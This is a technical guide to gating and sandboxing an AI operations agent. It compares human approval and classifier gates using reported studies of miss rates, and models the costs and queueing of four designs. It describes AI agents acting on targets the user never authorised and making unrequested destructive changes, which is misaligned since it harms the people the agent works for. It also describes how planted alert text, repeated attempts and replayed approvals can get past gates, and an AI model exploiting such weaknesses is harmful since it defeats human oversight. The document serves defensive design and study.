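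Suppose 40 of the shop's alerts each day require a script to read a payment company's status page. At 30 seconds per approval, asking a person every time would take 20 minutes a day. Remembering the first approval would save almost all of that time but might open the whole site to every later script, including one that an attacker had influenced. The shop should instead add an allowlist entry that permits only reading that page. It should keep asking about rare requests, because those prompts take little time overall and are more likely to get attention.

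Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers to test a standing approval that fixed the recipient, capped the number of uses and expired. For an approver who read the screen but sometimes missed details, the success rate of attempts to redirect a message fell from 20% to 0%. For one who often approved without reading, it rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, so the figures don't predict how staff would behave, but they suggest that a standing approval needs a more careful review than a single-use one.

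Some actions need one approval for many calls. If the database deletes the carts in batches of 10,000, the administrator can't usefully review 400 identical requests. One approval should cover the whole job, with a fixed statement, a limit of 4 million rows and an expiry time. "Single use" then means the job can run only once.

### What to save during the wait

While the administrator decides, the harness can pause the agent or let it work on something else. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the full call, gives the agent a reference number and lets it work on other tasks. When the answer arrives, the system loads the saved call, so the arguments can't change during the wait. But the agent's other work might alter the same table, so the harness must still check the table's state.

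If the harness does stop, it needs more than the call to continue later. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK separates three kinds of saved state:

| Saved state | What it restores |
|---|---|
| Run state | The harness's side: messages from the model, the state of its tools, approvals and the agent's place in the task |
| Session state | The connection to an existing sandbox |
| Snapshot | The files from a workspace, copied into a new sandbox |

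A company can easily save one part of an agent's state and forget another. If it saves only a snapshot, for example, the agent has its script but not the conversation that explains why it wrote the script.

When a run resumes, the SDK uses any running sandbox that the application supplies. Otherwise it tries the session saved with the run state, then any session state saved separately. If it has none of these, it creates a new sandbox. The new sandbox may lack the agent's earlier work, so the shop's harness should check for a known file before the agent continues.

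The shop can keep the sandbox running, save a snapshot and stop it, or delete it. At the 23 cents per sandbox-hour calculated earlier for a full server, the three choices compare as follows for the wait from 14:02 to 16:40:

| Choice | Idle cost | Time to resume | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it running | About 61 cents | Almost none | Nothing, unless the sandbox fails |
| Save the files and stop it | Storage for the snapshot | A few seconds, plus loading the files | Running programs and open connections |
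| Delete it | None | About 4 seconds, plus any repeated work | Everything that the agent didn't save elsewhere |

OpenAI's snapshots also skip remote storage that the sandbox mounted as a folder. The files stay in the remote store, but they may change during the wait. Snapshots that include memory can also preserve running programs, but they carry the password risk described earlier.

The log excerpts and planted text that a waiting sandbox keeps are a bigger concern than the cost of keeping it. For the cart deletion, the shop should delete the sandbox, since the statement is already in a pull request and the findings are in a ticket. Keeping a sandbox makes sense when the agent has spent a long time preparing something it can't easily save, such as a running test system.

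The harness doesn't have to keep running during the wait if the session log is stored elsewhere, as it is in Anthropic's Managed Agents service. But the row count in the log is still from 14:02, so the agent should check the important facts again before planning further work.

Restoring old state can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's, returning a run to an earlier saved state let the same approved call execute twice. The shop should therefore record used approvals at the gateway, where restoring the harness can't erase them.

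### Issue the credential after the answer

If the credential broker issues a one-hour database token when the agent asks for approval at 14:00, the token expires at 15:00. A deletion attempted at 16:40 then fails, even if nothing else has changed. A three-hour token would let the job finish, but a usable credential would exist throughout the wait, before the administrator has agreed to anything.

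It is safer to issue the token just before the action:

1. The gateway stores the exact statement, the target, the table's fingerprint, the expected row count and the expiry time. The agent receives only a reference number.
2. The administrator approves the stored request from an account that the agent can't use.
3. When the pipeline is ready, the gateway checks that the approval is current and unused, and marks it as used in the same step.
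4. The broker issues a token that lasts 60 seconds and permits only this operation.
5. The database compares the table with the fingerprint and runs the deletion in a transaction. It keeps the result only if the row count is within the limit.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can issue such a token. It contains the digest of the approved call, and the target system accepts it only once. If the deletion takes longer than a minute, the database should check the token at the start and let the transaction finish.

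If the approval is marked as used before the deletion runs, a failed attempt needs a new approval. *Agenra* (2026), a research language for agent permissions, follows the same rule. Needing a new approval can be annoying after a brief network fault, but the gateway may be unable to detect whether a lost connection interrupted the deletion or only the reply. A person can check the table before approving a second attempt.

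The same problem affects tokens for anything else the agent was using. With OpenAI's SDK, an application that reconnects to a running sandbox can't change the sandbox's environment settings, so an expired token in those settings would stay there. This is another reason to have the broker attach credentials to each request.

### When the approval system fails

An approval request needs a time limit separate from the approval's expiry. Without one, an unanswered request may sit in a queue until someone clears it without much thought. The organization also has to decide what happens if the approval service breaks and how to act in an emergency.

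| Problem | If the gate fails open | If the gate fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | The change runs without review | The change waits, and so does the repair |
| The approval service is down | Every gated action can run without review | All gated actions stop until the service returns |
| An emergency needs a faster path | The agent can act at once, even on a false alarm | The outage may last longer |

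A gate that fails open approves a request when nobody answers, so an attacker would only have to make one when the administrators were likely to be away. The shop could send an unanswered request to a second administrator after 15 minutes and refuse it after an hour. Terraform also fails closed. If a script turns off Terraform's prompts and supplies neither a saved plan nor advance approval, Terraform stops with an error instead of making the change. The `-auto-approve` option lets the change go ahead without a prompt, so the shop should search its pipeline files for it.

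Failing closed when the approval service is down would do the shop little harm, since a 30-minute outage would delay two or three proposals. Failing open would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. Microsoft lists failing closed on errors among the design decisions for its agent governance toolkit. A malfunctioning agent might also cause an outage by sending too many requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven frameworks for a limit on the number of pending approvals within a run, and none had one.

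Stopping abruptly can cause damage. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends that when a control is missing or outdated, the system switch to a safer state the company has approved in advance. Where availability is critical, that may mean continuing to run in a controlled way. For the shop, the safer state could be an agent that still reads logs and writes tickets but can't change anything. A batched deletion could finish its current batch and then pause.

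Only a person should have a faster path in an emergency. The on-call engineer can have a separate emergency account that works without the approval service, alerts a colleague when someone logs in and expires after an hour. A second engineer reviews the changes the next day. The agent can prepare the command, but it must not hold the account's credentials or decide that an emergency exists, because someone could easily plant a false report of one in a log. Engineers should also practise using the account, since an expired password could leave nobody able to act.

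For a few reversible actions, such as restarting one web server, the shop could approve a limited rule in advance and let the agent act immediately. The rule might allow one restart per server per hour. The agent could then respond faster during an outage, while other changes would still need approval.

Any emergency change can make pending approvals stale. The engineer who rebuilt the carts table at 15:10 made one such change. Atlas' *Pre-Apply Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations* lists emergency hotfixes among the causes of this problem. For changes stored as a numbered series of files, Atlas used to run the next file without inspecting the database again. It now compares the database with the expected state first and blocks the change if they differ. Without such a check, any use of the emergency account should cancel every pending approval for the systems it touched.

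## How well people and classifiers judge at the gate

An approval can apply to exactly the action it was meant for and still be a mistake, because the person who gave it missed the danger. Approval fatigue makes this more likely, because people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic saw this fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, and has since measured how often people and a classifier gate each stop a dangerous command.

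### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

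The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's classifier gate, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also published how far the two overlapped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

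| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. A person who clicks through prompts therefore catches very few of the commands a classifier misses, though someone who reads them carefully might catch more.

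The study has several limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have read less closely than a developer whose own database was at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were obviously dangerous, so they were the easiest kind to catch. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for this test either, and a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%.

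Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect who was still being tested rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and fast clickers may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful testers did.

### What users do in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if nearly every request is harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that approval can reflect the reviewer's behaviour instead of the system's quality, since people with a queue of requests to clear may approve familiar actions quickly.

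The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so people evidently do push back when requests are few and each describes a whole piece of work. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% is evidence that users were paying attention but doesn't measure how often they caught dangerous actions.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permit any program in a given language, which amounts to permitting any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

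*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the files, with some reports falling into both groups. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes damage.

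According to Anthropic's containment report, experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they may still be supervising it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5% of software practitioners said they set limits on the agent before it starts, and 26.2% said they watch which files it reads. Dhanorkar (2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct, because agent-written code is hard to review (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*).

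Anthropic also compared real sessions that it collected in May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had already flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

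These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison fits the tester study, but it's weaker evidence.

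### How the classifier gate decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps as follows:

1. Actions that only read, and some routine work inside the project, go ahead without a check. So do actions that a user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any command.
2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
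3. If the quick check flags an action, the model goes through the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over. In a run with nobody to ask, the process ends.

The second check removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both checks together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

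With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

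The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of earlier calls. The agent's arguments therefore can't lead it to a bad decision, and text planted in a log doesn't reach it directly. But it also can't check facts that appear only in those results, such as who owns a server or how many carts a statement would delete.

This design works better for a developer who types instructions than for the shop. Most of the shop's runs start with an alert, so the classifier may have no user message to compare an action with. If the harness passes the alert to the classifier as a user message, any text planted in the alert could count as permission. The shop should give the classifier a fixed statement of what the agent may do and mark the alert as untrusted data.

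### Why the miss rate runs from 11% to 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April 2026. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for ordinary operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For example, a user might ask to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when the list also contains similarly named jobs that must stay. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised.

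The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| What happened to the 142 unauthorised actions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier examined and blocked them | 27 | 19% |
| The classifier examined and allowed them | 64 | 45% |
| The classifier never examined them | 51 | 36% |

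The last row comes from the routine work that auto mode exempts. Anthropic exempts this work on the assumption that developers can review it later through version control, but that assumption fails when an exempt action changes a live system. The miss rate is 70.3% for the actions that the classifier examined. Actions it didn't examine therefore explain about 11 percentage points of the 81% miss rate, and the difficulty of the cases explains most of the rest.

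| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised cases | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's internal cases | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Stress test, examined actions only | 91 actions from ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Stress test, all actions | 142 actions from ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

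Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure different work. Anthropic's cases came from everyday use, while the stress test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A classifier that isn't given the results of earlier calls has little chance of telling those targets apart.

The 81% also depends on the mix of tasks, since 78 of the 115 misses involved removing stored files. The team tested one model in simulated environments, with one run per request. A model did the grading, and a person who rechecked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. The researchers didn't give the same cases to people, so the test can't show that a human approver would have done better, though the user who made the request would at least know which job they meant.

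The results on high-impact targets are the most useful for a production agent. Auto mode was stricter on these targets, and its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but it also blocked 34.8% of the permitted actions, up from 9.2%. Stricter blocking is a poor substitute for knowing which targets the user has authorised. A fixed rule at the tool gateway can check that directly if the company keeps a list of who owns each target.

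Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now receives some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% when Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. No one has published a repeat of the stress test on the newer version, so its current miss rate on ambiguous requests is unknown.

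The benefit of a classifier gate also depends on the agent it checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the gate, so the gate had little to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly afterwards.

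### Independent tests of human approval

Researchers outside Anthropic have found people more alert than Anthropic did, though under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Many of these looked harmless on their own, such as sending a report to an approved auditor when the agent had filled it with data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

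| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a range that includes zero. The better screens also took people about twice as long as the short description and led them to refuse more harmless actions. At the last row's rate, people would wrongly refuse about 500 of the shop's 3,600 prompts a day, but only about 6 of its 44 proposed changes.

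In the preregistered study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these actions.

In a second group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of them. The shop therefore shouldn't expect the 89% from the tester study if its classifier only alerts a person instead of blocking the action itself.

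A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask me", which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Some of these approvals reflect disagreement about what counts as excessive. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

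The people in these two studies did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, probably in part because they saw so many bad requests. Half of the actions were unsafe in one study and 7 in 18 were excessive in the other, and neither session was long enough for habits to form. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in production. These figures are best read as showing how well people can judge when they have good information and have not yet formed habits.

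### The arithmetic for 3,600 prompts a day

If 1 in 10,000 of the shop's 3,600 daily prompts is dangerous, the shop sees 0.36 dangerous prompts a day, or about one every three working days. The number that get through each day is 0.36 times the share that the check misses.

| Who checks all 3,600 prompts | Share missed | Dangerous actions let through per day | Working days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
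| A person, at the tester study's average | 86.4% | 0.31 | 3 |
| A person who has seen 50 or more prompts | 95% | 0.34 | 3 |
| The classifier, on clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 0.04 | 25 |
| The classifier, on Anthropic's real cases | 17% | 0.06 | 16 |
| The classifier, on ambiguous requests it examines | 70.3% | 0.25 | 4 |

The second row is more realistic for a person. With a prompt every eight seconds, a single approver would get past the fiftieth in under seven minutes.

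The daily figures assume a danger rate of 1 in 10,000 and rise or fall in proportion to it. The comparison between a person and the classifier doesn't depend on that rate, but it does depend on the kind of danger. The classifier lets through about an eighth as many obvious dangers as a person does. That advantage may disappear if the shop's dangerous requests mostly come from ambiguous instructions, and nobody has measured how well people judge those cases.

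A false-block rate of 0.4% would stop about 14 harmless commands a day, and the agent usually needs one more attempt after each. The classifier would also block about one dangerous command every three days. A person who reviewed everything it blocked would find one real danger in about 46 cases, instead of one in 10,000. This is a much better use of a person's time, but 45 false alarms for each real one could still create the same habit of clicking.

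An attacker can keep trying, so a random rate of 1 in 10,000 is a poor model of attacks. If the classifier misses 7% of attacks and a hijacked agent makes three attempts before a person takes over, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, assuming the attempts are independent. Someone who can plant text in the shop's logs can also try again the next day.

Even at its best rate, the classifier lets through about ten dangerous actions in a year of 250 working days. That may be tolerable if the worst of them restarts a server, but not if one deletes the production database. The shop therefore still has to keep database deletion out of the agent's reach or behind a gate that the agent can't avoid.

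### Fewer gates in better places

The first step is to remove prompts that don't need anyone's judgement. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% among Anthropic's own developers. The same cut would leave the shop with 576 prompts a day, or one every 50 seconds, which is still too many to read carefully. If every dangerous request involved leaving the sandbox, one in 1,600 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous, up from one in 10,000. The cut might be smaller for an operations agent that constantly needs production systems.

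Fixed rules can handle any remaining request that a rule can decide, and a classifier can judge most of the others. People should then review only a few kinds of request, mainly plans for substantial work and changes that are hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific workflows, uses a similar division. Its agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project, but a person has to confirm riskier writes and every workflow submission.

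So at the shop, people review each day's 4 database changes and 40 code changes, along with the plan behind any large change. Log searches and diagnostic scripts that can't escape their sandbox don't need approval prompts.

Each remaining request should show what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and reports its effects. In one case, auto mode had allowed a database update the user had asked for, but a hidden step in the update also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, but the approver was a model rather than a person. A trial run on a copy of the carts table would give the shop's administrator the same kind of evidence.

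Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. This doesn't contradict the tester study, which measured people clicking through routine prompts rather than closely examining one important change.

Some of its customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes a cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches Terraform, AWS or live services. Anthropic selected these customers, so they don't show how common the practice is. An unattended agent can't make this switch. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs in Anthropic's cloud normally start in auto mode, and if the classifier keeps blocking, a prompt waits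 until someone opens the session. The shop therefore has to mark its high-stakes actions in advance.

Nobody has shown that cutting the number of prompts makes people better at catching danger in production, which weakens the case for fewer gates. In Yan's study, participants who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less than those who saw 18, although both numbers are small. Anthropic's figures show that people do worse after many prompts, but they don't show that an approver with 44 requests a day does well. Fewer gates also make it easier to miss the combined effect of several permitted steps.

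The shop can measure its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. After telling staff about the tests, it could add a change that looks harmful but does nothing to the queue twice a week and record whether the reviewer stops it. Half a year would give 52 results. If reviewers caught 26 of them, their true catch rate would probably lie between 37% and 63%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from approving out of habit.

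The same records can show when the agent is ready for more freedom. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, since hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that it can safely replace credentials. It also recommends counting proposals that people rejected or left unanswered, because a record of only executed actions makes the agent look safer than it is.

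## What four designs cost in the running example

The shop can combine sandboxes, networks, credentials and gates in many ways. Four complete designs cover most of the range:

- Design A has no sandbox. The agent runs on a company server with working credentials, and a person approves every action that isn't a plain read.
- Design B puts the agent's commands in a sandbox on the same server and limits their outgoing traffic. A person sees a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond those limits.
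- Design C puts the harness and its scripts together in a virtual machine inside the production network. A tool gateway lets reads through and holds other calls for approval.
- Design D runs the harness on its own server and the scripts in a remote sandbox in a separate network. A broker attaches read-only credentials, and every change goes through the pipeline after review.

### Reviewer time

At 20 seconds each, the 3,600 daily prompts in design A take 20 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people. The 20 seconds is an assumption, in line with the times that Hossain and colleagues measured for their two simplest screens. Each extra second of reading per prompt adds an hour a day, so using their screen with the full history would take almost 39 hours a day.

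If the sandbox in design B cuts prompts by the 84% reported earlier, the remaining 576 take 3.2 hours. If it cuts them by only half, the rest take 10 hours.

For design C, assume that the gateway holds one call per alert, such as a restart, in addition to the proposed changes. At 20 seconds each, those 200 approvals take 1.1 hours.

Design D has no routine prompts, but engineers review all 44 changes. They spend 10 minutes on each of the 40 code changes and 15 on each of the 4 database changes, for a total of 460 minutes, or about 7.7 hours.

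B's total is lower than D's, but the two totals don't cover the same work. In B, the only check on a code change could be a 20-second look at a prompt. A fair comparison would include a full review of the changes in every design.

The designs also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The table applies the earlier estimate for allowlist requests, half an hour a day, to each part that needs regular attention. B has two such parts (sandbox settings and the allowlist), C also has two (the virtual machine's image and the gateway's rules), and D has four (the sandbox image, the allowlist, the gateway's rules and the broker).

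| Hours of staff time a day | Prompts | Review of 44 changes | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 7.7 | 0 | 27.7 |
| B | 3.2 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| C | 1.1 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| D | 0 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The upkeep figures are too rough for the small difference between C and D to be meaningful. D also takes longer to build. If an engineer took eight weeks to build the gateway, the broker and the separate network, that work would add about 40 minutes a day when spread over two years.

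B could have the lowest total if a model screened its prompts. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that did this before Claude Code had a classifier gate. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and the prototype sent sensitive ones to a person in Slack. At that rate, the shop's staff would see 58 prompts a day, which would take 19 minutes, and B's total would fall to about 9 hours.

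Giving up the full review would save much more time, cutting B from 11.9 hours a day to 4.2, but 44 changes would then reach production after only a glance. The choice between B and D therefore depends mostly on whether the shop would review the agent's changes anyway. A shop that already reviews its engineers' code has little reason to exempt an agent's.

### How long a change waits for review

One approver could just about fit 7.7 hours of reviewing into an eight-hour day, but changes would wait a long time. Changes arrive at irregular intervals, and an approver who is busy 96% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

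A simple queueing model shows the effect. It uses four quantities:

- λ is the number of changes that arrive per minute, or 44 ÷ 480 = 0.092.
- s is the average review time, or 460 ÷ 44 = 10.5 minutes.
- c is the number of approvers.
- ρ is the share of the day that each approver is busy, or λs ÷ c.

The average time from proposal to decision, T, is then:

- with one approver, T = s ÷ (1 − ρ)
- with two approvers, T = s ÷ (1 − ρ²)

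With one approver, ρ is 0.958 and T is about 251 minutes, or 4.2 hours. With two, ρ is 0.479 and T is about 14 minutes.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for enforcing rules on agents, gives the average wait before a review starts, for any number of approvers, as P ÷ (c/s − λ), where P is the chance that a change has to wait. The same model gives the share of changes still waiting after ten minutes.

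| Approvers | Each is busy | Average time to a decision | Still waiting for a reviewer after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% of the day | 4.2 hours | 92% |
| 2 | 48% | 14 minutes | 11% |
| 3 | 32% | 11 minutes | 1% |

The second approver adds no total reviewing time, because two people share the same 7.7 hours, but reviews interrupt their other work. The 14-minute figure applies only if one of them stops other work as soon as a change arrives, and it would be higher if both were in a meeting.

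The model assumes that changes arrive at random (Poisson arrivals) and that review times vary randomly around their average (exponential review times). If every review took exactly 10.5 minutes, the average delay with one approver would fall to about 2.2 hours. Real alerts often come in bursts, which would lengthen the delay.

The 4.2 hours is also a long-run average, calculated with unfinished reviews carrying over to the next day. The backlog that produces it would take weeks to build up. If the approver stayed late every evening to clear the queue, the average would be roughly an hour.

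If a single approver spent half a minute longer on each review, changes would arrive faster than the approver could finish them, and the queue would keep growing. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this trade-off between careful review and delay by counting the waiting each review causes for other tasks against that review. In that model, the best policy is to skip the check when the risk is below a threshold. Above the threshold, review time rises with the logarithm of the perceived risk, so a change ten times as risky gets more time, but not ten times as much.

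Prompts also form a queue. Design A needs at least three full-time approvers, since two could handle only 16 of the 20 hours. With three, each prompt takes about 48 seconds, including 28 seconds of waiting, so 18 prompts delay an alert by more than 14 minutes. In Design B, each prompt takes about 33 seconds with one approver, and the roughly three prompts per alert add 1.6 minutes. These figures are slight overestimates, because an agent waiting at one prompt can't send another.

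*SARC* concludes that a company has to choose its approval rules and staffing together. A stricter rule sends more actions to human reviewers, and the wait for approval grows fastest when those reviewers are already almost fully occupied.

### Sandbox hours and start-up delay

If each investigation keeps a sandbox open for five minutes, 200 alerts use 16.7 sandbox-hours a day. At the rates in E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, a sandbox with 2 virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory costs about 23 cents an hour, or $3.84 a day for this workload. The hourly rate happens to match the earlier estimate for a full server of the shop's own.

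The shop could probably reserve less memory. Yan and colleagues found that a sample of 198 sandboxes at Amazon used, on average, 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9% of their reserved memory. E2B's default size, with half a GiB of memory, would cost $1.82 a day.

AWS charges differently for its AgentCore code sandbox. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, customers pay $0.0895 per processor-hour, only for the processor time they use, and $0.00945 per GB-hour for the peak memory reached so far. At 8 GB and with both processors busy a quarter of the time, the shop would pay about $2 a day.

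The gateway checks cost even less. AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 gateway calls and $0.000025 for each policy check. The shop's 12,000 daily calls would cost 36 cents, most of it for the policy checks.

AWS also sells a managed operations agent at $0.0083 for each second it works, or about $30 an hour, so the same 16.7 hours would cost about $500. That price covers the whole agent, of which a $4 sandbox is likely to be a small part. The 9.7 hours of staff time in design D would cost even more, at $970 a day, assuming a rate of $100 an hour.

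Computing costs matter mainly when sandboxes stay open while people decide. In design C, the agent's working state is in the virtual machine, so the shop may keep the machine running until someone approves the change. With one approver and an average wait of 4.2 hours, 44 changes would use 184 machine-hours and cost about $42 a day, ten times as much as the investigations. With two approvers, the waiting would cost about $2.30 a day. Design D avoids this expense because the proposed change is in a pull request, so the shop can delete the sandbox without waiting for approval.

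Start-up delay is small in every design. Based on the earlier figures, D adds about 5.5 seconds per alert, with 3.7 seconds to create a guarded sandbox, 0.6 seconds for network trips and 1.2 seconds for token exchanges. A command sandbox or virtual machine usually starts in under a second.

### What stops when a component fails

D has more parts than the other designs, so more things can break. Suppose the harness server, gateway, broker and sandbox service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All four would then be working at once 99.6% of the time. The shop would lose about eight working hours a year, equivalent to less than one alert a day.

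| What fails | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Approvers are away | A stops at the first action that isn't a read. B stops when a command needs an exception, and C when the gateway holds a call. D finishes its investigations, but its changes wait. |
| Sandbox or virtual machine can't start | B stops running scripts, or runs them unprotected if it fails open. C stops completely. D can still search logs and write tickets. |
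| Egress proxy | Scripts in B and D lose their network access. C may stop completely if its harness calls the model through the proxy. |
| Tool gateway | C and D can't reach company systems through their tools, so useful work stops. |
| Credential broker | D can't read any system that requires a login. |
| Harness server | All runs pause in A, B and D. A new harness can resume them if the session log is stored elsewhere. |
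| Release pipeline | D can propose changes but nobody can apply them the usual way. An engineer has to use the emergency account. |
| Production network | C goes down with the shop, when its help would be most useful. |

The failures may not be independent. In one of Amazon's training campaigns, 12 of 39 runs had trouble with the shared service that admits new containers. Across the whole campaign, only 69.5% of recorded starts got a sandbox, partly because each retry in those 12 runs counted as a new start. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of starts got one. The shop should check whether its gateway, broker and sandboxes share a login system, name server or cluster, since a fault there could stop all of them at once.

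Most of these faults only delay work, because the design fails closed. The exception in the table is a command sandbox that fails open, which is a reason to change that default before choosing B.

### The four designs compared

The table assumes three approvers for A's prompts and one each for B's and C's. Engineers review the changes separately. With two people, the average change takes 14 minutes in every design.

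| Design | Blast radius | Added delay per investigation | Staff time a day | Computing cost a day | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Prompts only | All seven systems | 14 minutes | 27.7 hours | None | A tired approver accepts a destructive command |
| B. Command sandbox | The working folder and permitted destinations, or everything on the server after a bad exception | 1.6 minutes | 11.9 hours | Almost none | Someone approves a command that runs outside the sandbox |
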